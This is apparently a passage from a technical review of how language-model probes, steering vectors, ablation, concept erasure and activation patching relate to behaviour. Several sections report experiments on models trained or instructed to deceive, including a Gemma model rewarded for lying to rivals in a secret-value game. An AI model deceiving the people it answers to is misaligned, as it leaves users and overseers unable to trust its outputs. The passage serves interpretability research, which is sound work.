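In several of the successes, the researchers also built the direction from a contrast between responses. The format direction compares two tokens the model might write, the tool vector compares two headings, and Kumaran and colleagues included the option to abstain in their margin. In two of the failures, the researchers contrasted properties of the prompt, such as whether an entity was real or whether a loss was settled. A contrast between responses is more likely to capture whatever the later layers use to produce those responses.

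Steering changed the output when the direction tracked surprise, a property of the incoming text, but did not help when it tracked overthinking, a property of the model's own answers. The refusal direction could track a property of either the prompt or the response, because Arditi and colleagues compared harmful prompts with harmless ones, and the model's responses differed along with the prompts.

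The studies differ in model, layer, steering strength and measure of success, so comparing them cannot isolate one factor. The best evidence comes from two studies that each compared a success with a failure within a single model. Galeone and colleagues compared format with fabrication, and Liu compared refusal with overthinking. Two pairs of behaviours are too few to establish a rule, and in both pairs the success differs from the failure in several ways.

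## What does removing or replacing a representation show?

Most of the experiments so far added a vector to a model's activations, which tests whether a direction is enough to produce a behaviour. Removing a direction tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour, and a direction can pass either test but fail the other.

Suppose two signals in a model, s and t, are both 1 on every harmful request and 0 on every harmless one. A probe for either signal predicts refusals perfectly. The effect of intervening on s alone depends on how the later layers combine the two signals:

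| The model refuses if | Add s to a harmless request | Remove s from a harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| s or t is 1 | It refuses | It still refuses |
| s and t are both 1 | It complies | It complies |
| s is 1 | It refuses | It complies |
| t is 1 | It complies | It still refuses |

In the first row, s is enough to cause a refusal but isn't needed, because t is a backup. In the second row, s is needed but isn't enough. Anyone who ran only one of the two tests would be unable to tell one of these rows from the last, where s does nothing.

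Adding a vector can also produce a behaviour through a direction that the model doesn't normally use, like the switch in the coin machine that was off in every recorded run.

Removing a component requires choosing a replacement value, because an activation always has some value along every direction. Ablation as defined earlier sets the value to zero. But if the values on ordinary text lie between 8 and 12, zero is an extreme value that the later layers never received in training, so setting the value to zero does more than remove information. Many researchers therefore substitute the average value, or values from other prompts.

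### Erasing a property from the activations

Ablating a probe's direction often leaves behind much of the information about the property. In the earlier example with two entries, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.999. If we subtract everything along its direction, the class averages still differ by 1.35 along the remaining direction, and a new probe gets an AUROC of 0.74. So a behaviour that survives this ablation might still depend on the property.

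Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, dealt with this by repeating the projection, a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Subtract everything that lies along the classifier's weights.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until no classifier does appreciably better than always guessing the most common class.

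INLP can remove far more than the property. In the two-entry example, the classes differed on average only in the first entry, but the second round removes the only remaining direction, so nothing is left of the activation.

*LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, a method that needs no repetition. It relies on a theorem that a linear classifier can get no lower an average penalty than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. The penalty here is the usual kind used in training, such as cross-entropy. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear classifier's average penalty on a class is at least what it would be if every example sat at the class average. If the class averages are the same, the classifier can therefore do no better than if all the examples were identical.

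So the task is to make the class averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. LEACE rescales the space so that the activations vary equally in every direction, removes the direction that separates the class averages there, and then undoes the rescaling. For two classes, this simplifies to

new h = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·Δμ)] Δμ

where μ is the overall average activation, Δμ the mean difference and w = Σ⁻¹Δμ the best probe. LEACE therefore uses the filter to measure how much to subtract, and subtracts it along the pattern.

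In the two-entry example, LEACE leaves the second entry unchanged and replaces the first with its best linear estimate from the second. This preserves the disturbance the entries share. With classes of equal size, the average squared change is 1.19. Setting the first entry to its overall average would also make the class averages equal, but the average squared change would be 2.10. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that ordinary removal of a steering direction is the special case of LEACE in which the activations have zero mean and vary equally and independently in every direction.

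Making the class averages equal doesn't remove every trace of a property. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still have an informative AUROC. Suppose one class always scores 0, while the other scores 1 nine times in ten and −9 otherwise. Both classes average 0, but the second scores higher 90% of the time, giving an AUROC of 0.9. Later layers are non-linear and could use such a difference. *LEACE* conjectures that hiding a property from every non-linear classifier also damages the rest of the activation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

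### Does ease of decoding indicate importance?

Elazar and colleagues used INLP to test whether the properties that probes detect most accurately also affect a model's predictions most. They studied BERT, an early transformer that predicts the word at each position from the text on both sides. They erased one grammatical property at a time from its last layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word. Before any erasure, BERT was right 94% of the time, because the input in this version of the test included the word itself.

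| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of guessing | Words right after erasing the property | Words right after erasing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (such as "subject") | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (such as "person") | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
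| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was only 0.09. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase boundaries are a clear case. A probe could find them easily, yet erasing them did no harm. (When the researchers hid the words from BERT, erasing phrase ends cost 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for random directions, so BERT may use them a little.)

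The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret because INLP removed so many directions that erasing random ones did almost as much damage. With the words hidden, accuracy fell to 4.7% either way. Elazar and colleagues also gave the erased property back to the model as an extra input and retrained the final step. Accuracy recovered fully for most properties but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so INLP must have removed other useful information too.

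When *LEACE* repeated the experiment for parts of speech, INLP removed 360 dimensions from BERT's activations and a probe could still do better than guessing, while the LEACE method removed 17. Erasure did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE, so the apparent location of the effect depended on the method. Probes detect parts of speech best at earlier layers, so anyone who used probe accuracy to choose where to intervene would have missed the layer where erasure mattered most.

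### A truth probe taken apart

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ablated the parts of a single probe. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer falsely when judging whether statements were true. A probe at layer 20 still distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features and ranked the features twice, once by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's and once by how much a small change in the feature would change the model's preference for "True" over "False".

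The two rankings had only 22 features in common among their top 200, although chance would give about 2. The researchers then ablated sets of 16 features:

| Features ablated | Answers that flipped | Relative change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest estimated effect on the answer | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Largest contribution to the probe score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
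| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Intervening on features that ranked high for both the probe and the model's sensitivity flipped twice as many answers as intervening on the features most aligned with the probe, but changed the probe score much less. With 54 of these shared features, 27% of answers flipped. The gap was smaller when the researchers chose features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, and features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 8.5%.

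The random features are a weak control because most SAE features are inactive on any given text and removing an inactive feature does nothing. A better comparison is between the probe-aligned features and the shared ones. Removing the shared features had more effect, even though they made up only 5.7% of the activation's length and the probe-aligned features made up 13.9%.

The probe had some causal relevance, since ablating its whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers. The fourth row of the table also comes from the probe, but takes into account how active each feature is. A feature can align closely with the probe and still contribute little to the score because it is rarely active. So the probe was a reasonable guide to the features that mattered, but only when its weights were combined with each feature's activity.

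Ablation also did not make the model honest. In a run with 800 statements, it changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Removing the shared features made the model less likely to answer "True", whether or not that was correct.

### Removing a suspected cause made the fault worse

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied a fault that language models develop early in training and later lose. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". After 2,000 training steps, a small Pythia model usually favoured the repeated name, "John", choosing correctly between the two names on only 95 of 300 prompts.

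The fault may occur because the model detects the repetition and boosts the repeated name. Its activations contain a direction that distinguishes repeated names from new ones. Subtracting this direction at strengths of 1, 2 and 4 reduced the number of correct choices to 87, 81 and 69, although it should have increased the number if the direction caused the fault. Subtracting random directions, or a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels, changed little.

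So the model's later layers did respond to the direction, but it was helping slightly, and removing it to repair the model would have made the fault worse. Dahiya and Blondin traced the fault to 21 attention heads that copied the repeated name towards the output. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repetition raised the correct name's score relative to the repeated name's by 0.80, which turned an average disadvantage of 0.75 into a small advantage.

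### Later layers can compensate

An ablation can have little effect because other parts of the network make up for it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this in a 7-billion-parameter model that was completing factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and compared two quantities:

- The direct effect is how much the layer's output contributes to the score of the model's preferred next token if no later layer changes what it does.
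- The total effect is how much that score changes when the later layers respond to the ablation.

The total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. At middle layers, the later layers restored about 70% of the lost score, so ablating a layer that directly contributed 2 points would lower the score by only about 0.6.

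Part of the compensation came from later attention layers, which contributed more when an earlier one was missing. The rest came from feed-forward blocks near the end of the model, which normally lower the preferred token's score but lowered it less after the ablation. It's unclear why a network would learn to compensate, since nobody ablates its layers during training. McGrath and colleagues warn that a weak ablation effect doesn't mean a component is unimportant, and that more important components may be better protected.

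This experiment ablated whole layers, not single directions. But a similar effect occurs in ordinary runs and also affects steering. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer added. When they doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes supplied some of it instead.

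The correction applied only along some directions, where the next layer subtracted about as much as the previous one had added. Along others, the next layer added about half as much again. A push along one of the corrected directions would largely disappear one layer later. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this may be why steering sometimes needs very large pushes, but they didn't test this with steering experiments.

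### Patching can wake a dormant pathway

Patching along a direction can change a model's answer even when the model doesn't use that direction in ordinary runs. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain how this happens.

Suppose the activation at some layer has two entries. The first is 1 for landmarks in Paris and −1 for landmarks in Rome, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, although raising it would make the model more likely to answer "Paris". The activation is therefore (1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and (−1, 0) for the Colosseum. Neither entry contributes to the answer, which the model gets from another part of the network.

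The component along the direction v = (0.71, 0.71) is 0.71 for the Eiffel Tower and −0.71 for the Colosseum. Patching this component from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run adds 1.41v, or (1, 1), so the activation becomes (0, 1). The second entry is now 1, and the model moves towards placing the Colosseum in Paris.

Patching either entry alone would do nothing, because later layers don't use the first, and the second is the same in both runs. The direction v combines the two entries, so patching along v uses the difference between the runs in the first entry to change the second, which is normally dormant but can affect the output.

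A researcher is unlikely to pick such a direction by chance, but may well find one by searching for the direction whose patch has the greatest effect, as Geiger and colleagues do with trained rotations. Makelov and colleagues found one in a GPT-2 feed-forward layer that earlier work had judged nearly irrelevant to the task. They argue that patches to the residual stream are less prone to the problem.

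To check whether a patching result is an illusion, researchers split the patched direction into the part that the next weight matrix ignores and the part that it uses, then patch along the second part alone. If the effect mostly disappears, they call the original result an illusion.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test can reject directions that a network uses. Their example is a network with three hidden units. An input x produces the activation (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the output equals x. The third unit carries x to the output. If we patch it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, the output changes from 1 to 5. The part of this unit's direction that the output weights use is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and Wu and colleagues calculate that patching along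 it raises the output only to 1.8.

That calculation depends on leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its reduced length. Patching along a direction normally requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling to that length makes the output 5 again. Rescaling therefore removes the apparent illusion in Wu and colleagues' own example, although they say it would make the illusion larger.

Their other objections are stronger. Activations naturally vary in ways that the next weight matrix ignores, so a direction can include some of this variation without being suspect. The evidence from the real model, GPT-2, is also thin. Patches in its feed-forward layers produced the predicted answer at most 4.2% of the time, although the model solves the task 91.6% of the time. The patches shifted the scores of the two names but rarely changed which name scored higher.

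The dispute is partly about what to call the result. Wu and colleagues consider a dormant pathway a fact about the network worth discovering. Makelov and colleagues accept that such a pathway could be two real signals that normally cancel out, but they find it implausible that nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating parts of a network would contain such a pair. Both sides can accept that the patch changes the output, and that this alone doesn't show how the model produces its answer when nobody intervenes.

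### Activations that the model never produces

In the landmark example, the patched activation (0, 1) doesn't occur in any ordinary run. Neither does (1, 0, 5), which the harmless patch produces in the network with three units, because every real input gives the first and third units equal values. So an activation outside the normal range doesn't by itself invalidate an experiment. But to draw conclusions about ordinary runs, we have to assume that the later layers treat the unfamiliar activation the same way as familiar ones.

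That assumption can fail badly. *LEACE* also describes erasing part-of-speech information at every layer of a language model, fitting each layer's erasure after applying the earlier ones. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, this raised the prediction loss from 0.62 to 3.20 bits per byte, while erasing random directions raised it only to 0.63. At first, the model appears to depend heavily on part-of-speech information.

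But a predictor that ignores the context and uses only how common each token is has a loss of 2.66. The missing property alone can't explain why the model did worse than that, because a model with no information about the context could have matched it. The erasure must also have made the later layers malfunction. In LLaMA models, the loss stayed below the context-free predictor's (1.84 against 2.90 for the 13-billion-parameter version), so those results are better evidence that the models use parts of speech.

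### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Researchers have used patching to locate facts. If patching one component from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run makes the model answer "Paris", that component seems to hold the landmark's location. A natural next step is to edit that component's weights to change the model's belief.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Hase and colleagues, found that the location of a fact in a model was a poor guide to where editing works. Edits could succeed in layers where the fact did not appear to be stored. Many earlier papers had checked a location by editing there and finding that the model's answers changed. Hase and colleagues point out that this check does not show whether edits work better where the evidence for the location is stronger, whether edits have to be made there, or whether another place would work better.

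Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction has approximately the same effect as a simple kind of weight edit, so an edit can also work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

### How to read a null result and a positive one

If removing a direction doesn't change the model's behaviour, later layers may not use that direction. But the model may instead have a backup, later layers may have compensated, or the removal may have been incomplete. Training new probes at that layer and later ones after the removal can help distinguish these cases. If a new probe still detects the property, the experiment hasn't tested whether the behaviour needs that property to be represented.

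The effects of removed features can also cancel out. When Tiwari and colleagues ablated more and more of the shared features, the share of flipped answers rose to 31% at 96 features, then fell to 10% at 126, because the last features removed had pushed the answer the other way. Someone who ablated only the full set would have greatly underestimated the effects of the features in it.

The number of prompts also limits what a null result can show. If an ablation changes none of 100 answers, the true rate of changed answers could still be as high as 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). An operator who wants to prevent a rare but dangerous behaviour may care about rates well below that.

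If adding a vector doesn't change the model's behaviour, the vector may have been too small, the next layer may have cancelled it, or the behaviour may need a second signal that was absent.

When an intervention gives a positive result, the main question is whether its content mattered or only the disruption it caused. In the model that preferred the repeated name, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the activation at the name's second mention with one from a prompt that had a different name there. The correct name's relative score rose by 0.95. Replacing the activation with random numbers, scaled to the same length, raised the score by 0.92. The patch therefore worked almost entirely by destroying something harmful in the original activation, rather than by conveying that the name was not a repetition.

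The evidence we need from an intervention depends on our purpose. To explain how a model normally produces a behaviour, we need evidence that it uses the direction in ordinary runs, so an effect through a normally dormant pathway would mislead us. An operator who only wants to produce the behaviour can use such a pathway if it works on new prompts and the side effects are tolerable. To prevent the behaviour by removing a direction, the operator needs the behaviour to depend on that direction in every context that matters, because a backup mechanism could otherwise still produce it on some prompts.

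## How can one test whether a predictive direction will control a behaviour?

A probe's accuracy on recorded runs corresponds to the association between a surrogate and an outcome across patients. A regulator who knows only a new drug's effect on the surrogate also needs evidence of an association across trials. Likewise, someone who plans to change a model's behaviour by raising a probe score needs evidence that interventions which raise the score more also change the behaviour more.

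### Four pushes with the same effect on the score

Suppose a model refuses 30% of a set of requests, and a probe predicts the refusals well. In the recorded runs, the refusal rate is 25 percentage points higher among requests whose probe score is one standard deviation higher. Researchers then try four pushes, each scaled to raise the score by exactly one standard deviation, and rerun the same requests:

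| Push along | Change in probe score | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|
| The mean difference between refused and accepted requests | +1 SD | +20 points |
| The probe's weights | +1 SD | +3 points |
| The difference between chemistry and history questions | +1 SD | 0 points |
| The difference between long and short requests | +1 SD | −8 points |

Judging by the recorded runs, every push should have added 25 points. Even if the researchers forecast the average of the four results, 3.75 points, for each push, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 10.2 points. Knowing the change in score can't improve the forecast, because every push changed the score by the same amount. The pushes differed only at right angles to the probe's direction, so those differences produced the different results.

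The researchers have still learned that pushing this model along the mean difference makes it refuse more often. But they couldn't use a fifth push's effect on the score to predict how it would affect refusal.

If the four pushes had added 21, 19, 20 and 20 points, the score would have been a good surrogate for pushes of that size. The researchers should then try pushes that raise the score by half a standard deviation, pushes that raise it by two, and pushes that leave it unchanged. A push that leaves the score unchanged should also leave refusals unchanged. If refusals do change, the behaviour responds to something the score doesn't measure, as in the interferon gamma trial, where patients had fewer infections although the surrogate stayed the same.

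### Where the comparison with drug trials fails

Researchers can rerun a network exactly and see the effect of a push on each request, whereas a drug trial measures average effects on groups of people. They can therefore check whether the score rises on the requests where a higher score matters, which removes much of the danger of the surrogate paradox.

Researchers can also set any activation to any value. They can change the probe score while holding fixed every part of the activation at right angles to the probe direction, at least at the layer where the push occurs, whereas no drug changes only HDL cholesterol. A researcher with a small model can also test hundreds of pushes in a day, while medicine had only four large trials of CETP inhibitors to compare.

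In one respect, a probe score is less informative than a medical surrogate such as cholesterol. Researchers have to measure a drug's effect on cholesterol, but they can use simple arithmetic to calculate how pushing a model's activations at one layer will change the probe score at that layer.

Surrogates save doctors years of waiting, but a language model usually answers in seconds, so for most behaviours researchers don't need a surrogate and can just count how often the behaviour occurs. A surrogate is more useful for behaviours that are very rare or too dangerous to provoke.

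### Why the probe score is the wrong measure of success

Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, measured control of the probe score and control of the text separately. Their probe is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and they tuned the penalty separately for each layer. For each prompt and layer, they calculated the smallest push along the probe's weights that would make the probe almost certain:

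strength = (target score − current score) / length of the probe's weight vector

The toy activation has a score of 2.6 on a probe whose weights have length 1. A probability of 0.9999 corresponds to a score of 9.21, so the required strength is 9.21 − 2.6 = 6.61.

The probe reached its target in 100% of cases in all eight settings, each with at least 1,152 combinations of layer and prompt. The formula guarantees this result regardless of what the model then writes.

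Steering controlled the score completely but changed the writing only modestly. Gao and colleagues steered the model on neutral prompts about films and had another language model rate the results, with the method that produced each one hidden. In the 160 of 300 cases where every method produced valid output, the strength of the intended sentiment rose from 1.74 to 2.88 on a scale from 1 to 10. The rating for overall steering success was 6.05, compared with 5.61 for unsteered text.

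In one of their sample outputs, they pushed the activations until the probe gave a probability close to 1 for hateful content, but the model wrote a sentence praising diverse perspectives and an inclusive society.

### Grades of decodability and steerability

In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) define three increasingly demanding claims about a feature of a model's input, such as the height of a red mug that a robot has to pick up. They studied π0.5, a model that moves a robot arm based on camera images and a written instruction.

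- **Weak decodability:** a linear probe predicts the mug's height on new data that resembles its training data.
- **Strong decodability:** the same probe, without retraining, still gives the right value after someone changes the inputs that the feature depends on. If the instruction now names a blue bowl, the probe should give the height of the bowl.
- **Steerability:** pushing the activation along the probe's direction, until the score matches a higher mug, makes the robot move as it would if the mug really were higher.

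An earlier definition of controllability required only that an injected value carry through to later activations. Bhardwaj and colleagues reject it because it doesn't require the model's behaviour to change.

Their standard is also stricter than an operator may need. A push that makes a model refuse more often can be useful even if the refusals differ from those the model would give to a harmful request.

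The feature they tested was task progress, defined as the share of the task's time remaining. A probe at the first layer of the robot's language model predicted it with an R² of 0.95. When they replaced "pear" with "apple" in the instruction but kept the scene the same, the probe's output barely changed, although the robot had made no progress on the new task. The probe was apparently relying on the images. They trained another probe at layer 10 on data that included such swaps, and it responded to the instruction, but its R² on ordinary data fell to 0.33.

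To test steerability, researchers shifted the first layer's activations to represent 20% more progress through the task. Probes at later layers detected no change, and the robot's actions did not become more like those from later in the task.

Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their negative result is narrow, because they tried only one direction, at one layer and one strength. The direction also came from the first-layer probe, which had failed the test for strong decodability. They did not steer with the probe that responded to instructions, so task progress might still be steerable.

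### Can the behaviour move in both directions?

A steering experiment can't detect a decrease in a behaviour that never occurs, and it may miss an increase too. Jayabahu (2026) encountered this problem in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, which uses a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be either an ally or a rival. The model should tell allies the true value and rivals the wrong one. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it gave rivals the wrong value every time.

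A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals still recovered the true value from the rival conversations, with an AUROC of 1.000. Jayabahu then pushed the activations along this probe's direction to see whether the model would tell rivals the truth. The model told rivals the truth in none of 1,000 conversations at strengths of up to 8.6% of the activation's typical length, and in at most two at strengths of up to 1.35 times that length.

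Since the rate was zero before steering, the test could detect only an increase. Jayabahu counted the answer to which the model assigned the higher probability, so steering could have made the truthful answer far more probable without changing the count. Probabilities near zero can also hide an effect, since they hardly change even when steering changes the log-odds a lot, as Shafran and Geva's formula implies.

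A Qwen model trained on the same game also began at zero, but when the secret value was 1, a push of about twice the activation's typical length made it answer truthfully 57% of the time. A push half as strong had no effect. The larger push can disrupt many other things, so its effect isn't good evidence that the model normally uses the direction.

To avoid the problem, researchers can choose prompts on which the behaviour occurs sometimes but not always. They can also measure log-odds, not just count answers. Jayabahu had a more suitable model for this, a Gemma model that was instructed to deceive rivals but had no reward training. It told rivals the truth about a fifth of the time, and only when the secret value was 1.

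Jayabahu compared two directions in this model, one from a probe trained only on conversations with allies and one from a better truth detector. In conversations with allies, the true value and the answer the model should give are always the same, so the first probe could have learned either. At the last layer, it ranked rival conversations in almost exactly the wrong order. Yet at layer 32, pushing along its direction moved the share of truthful answers between 16% and 93% when the value was 1, while pushing along the better detector's direction moved it only between 37% and 52%.

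Even the stronger direction did not make models more honest in general. Jayabahu also used a version of the game in which the model had to work out the secret value, and a Qwen model was sometimes truthful for both values. Reversing the push raised truthful answers from 53% to 69% when the value was 1 but lowered them from 19% to 11% when it was 0, so the push favoured the answer "1". With equal numbers of both cases, truthful answers would have risen from about 36% to 40% overall, which might have looked like a small gain in honesty. Researchers can detect this bias by reporting results separately for each correct answer.

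### Several strengths

Once the behaviour can both increase and decrease in the test setting, the first step is to steer the model both ways along the direction, at several strengths. If the direction controls the behaviour, the effect should grow with strength over some range, and steering the opposite way should have the opposite effect.

A steering vector may work only within a narrow range of strengths. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and imitations of famous people. The intended trait usually became more pronounced at low strengths and less so at high ones, so a researcher who tested only high strengths could have wrongly concluded that the vector didn't work.

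A single strength can also distort comparisons between contexts. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, compared pushes on refusal in ordinary chat and in agents, which work through a task in steps and call tools. In each context, Pinto found the strength that produced half of the full effect. The last column gives the effect in the agent divided by the effect in chat, across the strengths tested:

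| Model and aim | Half-effect strength, chat | Half-effect strength, agent | Agent effect ÷ chat effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, more refusals | 4.8 | 5.9 | 0.07 to 1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, more refusals | 17.8 | 17.5 | 2.01 to 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, more refusals | 33.0 | 20.6 | 10.05 to 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fewer refusals | 17.0 | 6.2 | 2.61 to 0.87 |
| OLMo-2-7B, fewer refusals | 17.9 | 12.4 | 3.88 to 0.59 |

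In all five cases, steering had a larger effect in the agent at one strength and a smaller effect at another. For the larger Qwen model, a researcher could have reported that steering towards refusal worked ten times as well in the agent or slightly worse, depending on the strength tested. The full curves show that the agent responded to weaker steering.

### Random directions with an equal side effect

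The next step is to compare the direction with random ones, each scaled until it changes the model's next-token probabilities by the same average amount as the chosen vector does. Researchers often give the random directions the same length as the chosen vector instead, but this makes the comparison too easy, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) explains. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly at right angles to the directions the network uses, so at the same length it disturbs the output less.

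Suppose a push along the chosen direction raises the refusal rate by 20 percentage points, and a push of the same length in a random direction raises it by 1. The researcher then lengthens the random push until it disturbs the output as much as the chosen one, and it now raises the rate by 12 points. The chosen push therefore adds 8 points more than a random push that disturbs the output equally, compared with 19 points more than a random push of equal length.

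The number of random directions also matters. If the chosen direction were no better than a random one, it would still beat five random directions one time in six. To reduce that chance to one in twenty, the researcher needs nineteen.

### New contexts

A direction that passes on familiar prompts also needs testing on prompts that differ in wording, topic, length and answer format. Format matters especially when the direction comes from multiple-choice questions, because the direction may encode an answer's position or letter as well as its meaning.

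*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tested steering vectors with several answer formats and compared them with five random vectors of the same length. On a standardised scale, the average effect was 4.94 with the original answers and zero with the answers reversed. The vectors may have encoded both the meaning of an answer and its letter, because a vector that encoded only the meaning should have kept its effect, and one that encoded only the letter should have had the opposite effect. The effects were 5.49 and 4.71 with two other formats, so a researcher who had tested only those two would have concluded that the vectors worked in any format.

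### Removal as well as addition

A researcher who wants to prevent a behaviour, or to show that the model normally uses a direction, also has to remove the direction and check that the behaviour declines. If the behaviour doesn't change, the result means little unless the removal worked.

In Jayabahu's game, removing a probe's direction did not change the model's answers, but a new probe could still recover the secret value with an AUROC of 1.000. Removing two, four or eight directions at layer 32 reduced this to about 0.60, 0.59 and 0.61. Jayabahu had chosen 0.60 as the highest acceptable score, which two of the three results just met. But probes trained on shuffled labels rarely scored above 0.58, and all three results were higher. Some information about the value therefore remained, so the unchanged answers were no evidence that the model didn't use it. A limit based on shuffled labels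 is better than a round number.

### Output quality

The last test is whether the steered text remains coherent and relevant. Bas and Novak had another model rate coherence from 0 to 100, and steered answers averaged 49, compared with about 88 when they instead prompted the model to adopt the trait. Relevance to the question was 44, compared with around 80. The averages seem to include very strong steering, so the loss of quality at the best strength was probably smaller.

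Poor output can also distort the measurement of the behaviour. When Pinto pushed an OLMo-2-7B agent towards refusal, the effect was almost complete at strength 30, but at strength 43 the output broke down and the measured effect fell to zero. A curve fitted to all these points suggested that the agent needed a push 20 units stronger than in chat, yet the agent had first reached half of the full effect at a strength 3.6 units lower than in chat. Pinto excluded this case because the fitted midpoint was above the strength at which the output had collapsed.

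### Reading intermediate layers through the output vocabulary

Testing every direction at every layer takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for ways to forecast which ones will work. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, uses the logit lens, a method that treats an intermediate activation as if it came from the last layer:

1. Run the model on prompts with a known one-token answer, such as "Paris is the capital of".
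2. At each layer, pass the activation straight to the model's output step, skipping the remaining layers.
3. Record the share of prompts for which the correct answer ("France") is now the top token.

Billa tested this on 24 concepts, each with two possible answers, in five models, and steered with mean differences. The logit lens's highest accuracy at any layer predicted how much steering could raise the probability of the target answer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. For continents in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the logit lens gave the right answer up to 70% of the time, and steering raised the target's probability by 77 percentage points. For most concepts involving odd and even numbers, the logit lens was right less than 5% of the time, and steering did almost nothing.

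The method works because the mean-difference vector also passes through the output step. If that step turns the vector into a high score for "Paris", adding the vector should make "Paris" more likely. An ordinary probe doesn't test this: Billa's trained probes were over 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering at the early layers had no effect.

Part of the correlation comes from concepts that the logit lens never finds and that hardly respond to steering. Among concepts the lens found more than 10% of the time, the correlation was only about 0.5 in two smaller models, but at least 0.84 in three others. The 24 concepts also had closely matched prompts. Across five less uniform tasks, such as arithmetic and analogies, the correlation was 0.18 and not distinguishable from zero.

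Steering also failed for individual concepts. For one about odd and even numbers, the lens was right 27% of the time, but the mean difference didn't point towards the word "odd". For gender, the lens was right 50% of the time and the vector did point towards "she", but steering added only about one percentage point. Billa explains this by noting that "she" already had a probability of about 40%. That explanation seems incomplete, since 40% left plenty of room for an increase.

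The forecast's main limitation is that Billa validated it only on single-token answers. It may misidentify where to steer for honesty or other behaviours that unfold over a whole answer. In four models, the logit lens showed nothing in the first 70% to 80% of the layers, which would suggest steering in late layers. But Sadeghi and Becker found that steering LLaMA towards truthful answers worked at layer 10 of 32 and had almost no effect at layer 28.

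### Does class separation forecast steering?

A simpler way to forecast steerability is to measure the distance between the two classes of activations. Across 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found a correlation indistinguishable from zero (−0.045) between this distance and the strength of the trait in the steered text, although they had expected behaviours with more widely separated classes to be easier to steer. Galeone and colleagues likewise found that the angle between detecting and steering directions did not predict steerability.

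The result is hard to interpret because Bas and Novak describe the separation in one place as a difference between activations and in another as a difference between trait scores. They also measured how strongly the steered text showed the trait rather than how much steering increased it, so a model that is already agreeable will score high for agreeableness even if the steering vector has no effect.

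Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, got the opposite result with a measure that takes noise into account:

signal-to-noise ratio = (length of the mean difference)² / (total variance of one class + total variance of the other)

In the earlier example with two entries, the mean difference has length 2 and each class has a total variance of 2.2, so the ratio is 4/4.4, or 0.91. Adding ten entries that each have a variance of 1 and carry no information about the class lowers the ratio to 4/24.4, or 0.16. The best probe gives these entries zero weight, so its AUROC stays at 0.999. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how well a probe can predict.

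Bhattarai and Alhanai tested six models on 38 multiple-choice datasets. They defined steerability as how fast the intended answer's score rises, relative to the other answer's, as the push gets stronger. The correlation between steerability and the signal-to-noise ratio was 0.76, and it was 0.74 when they controlled for either the dataset or the layer.

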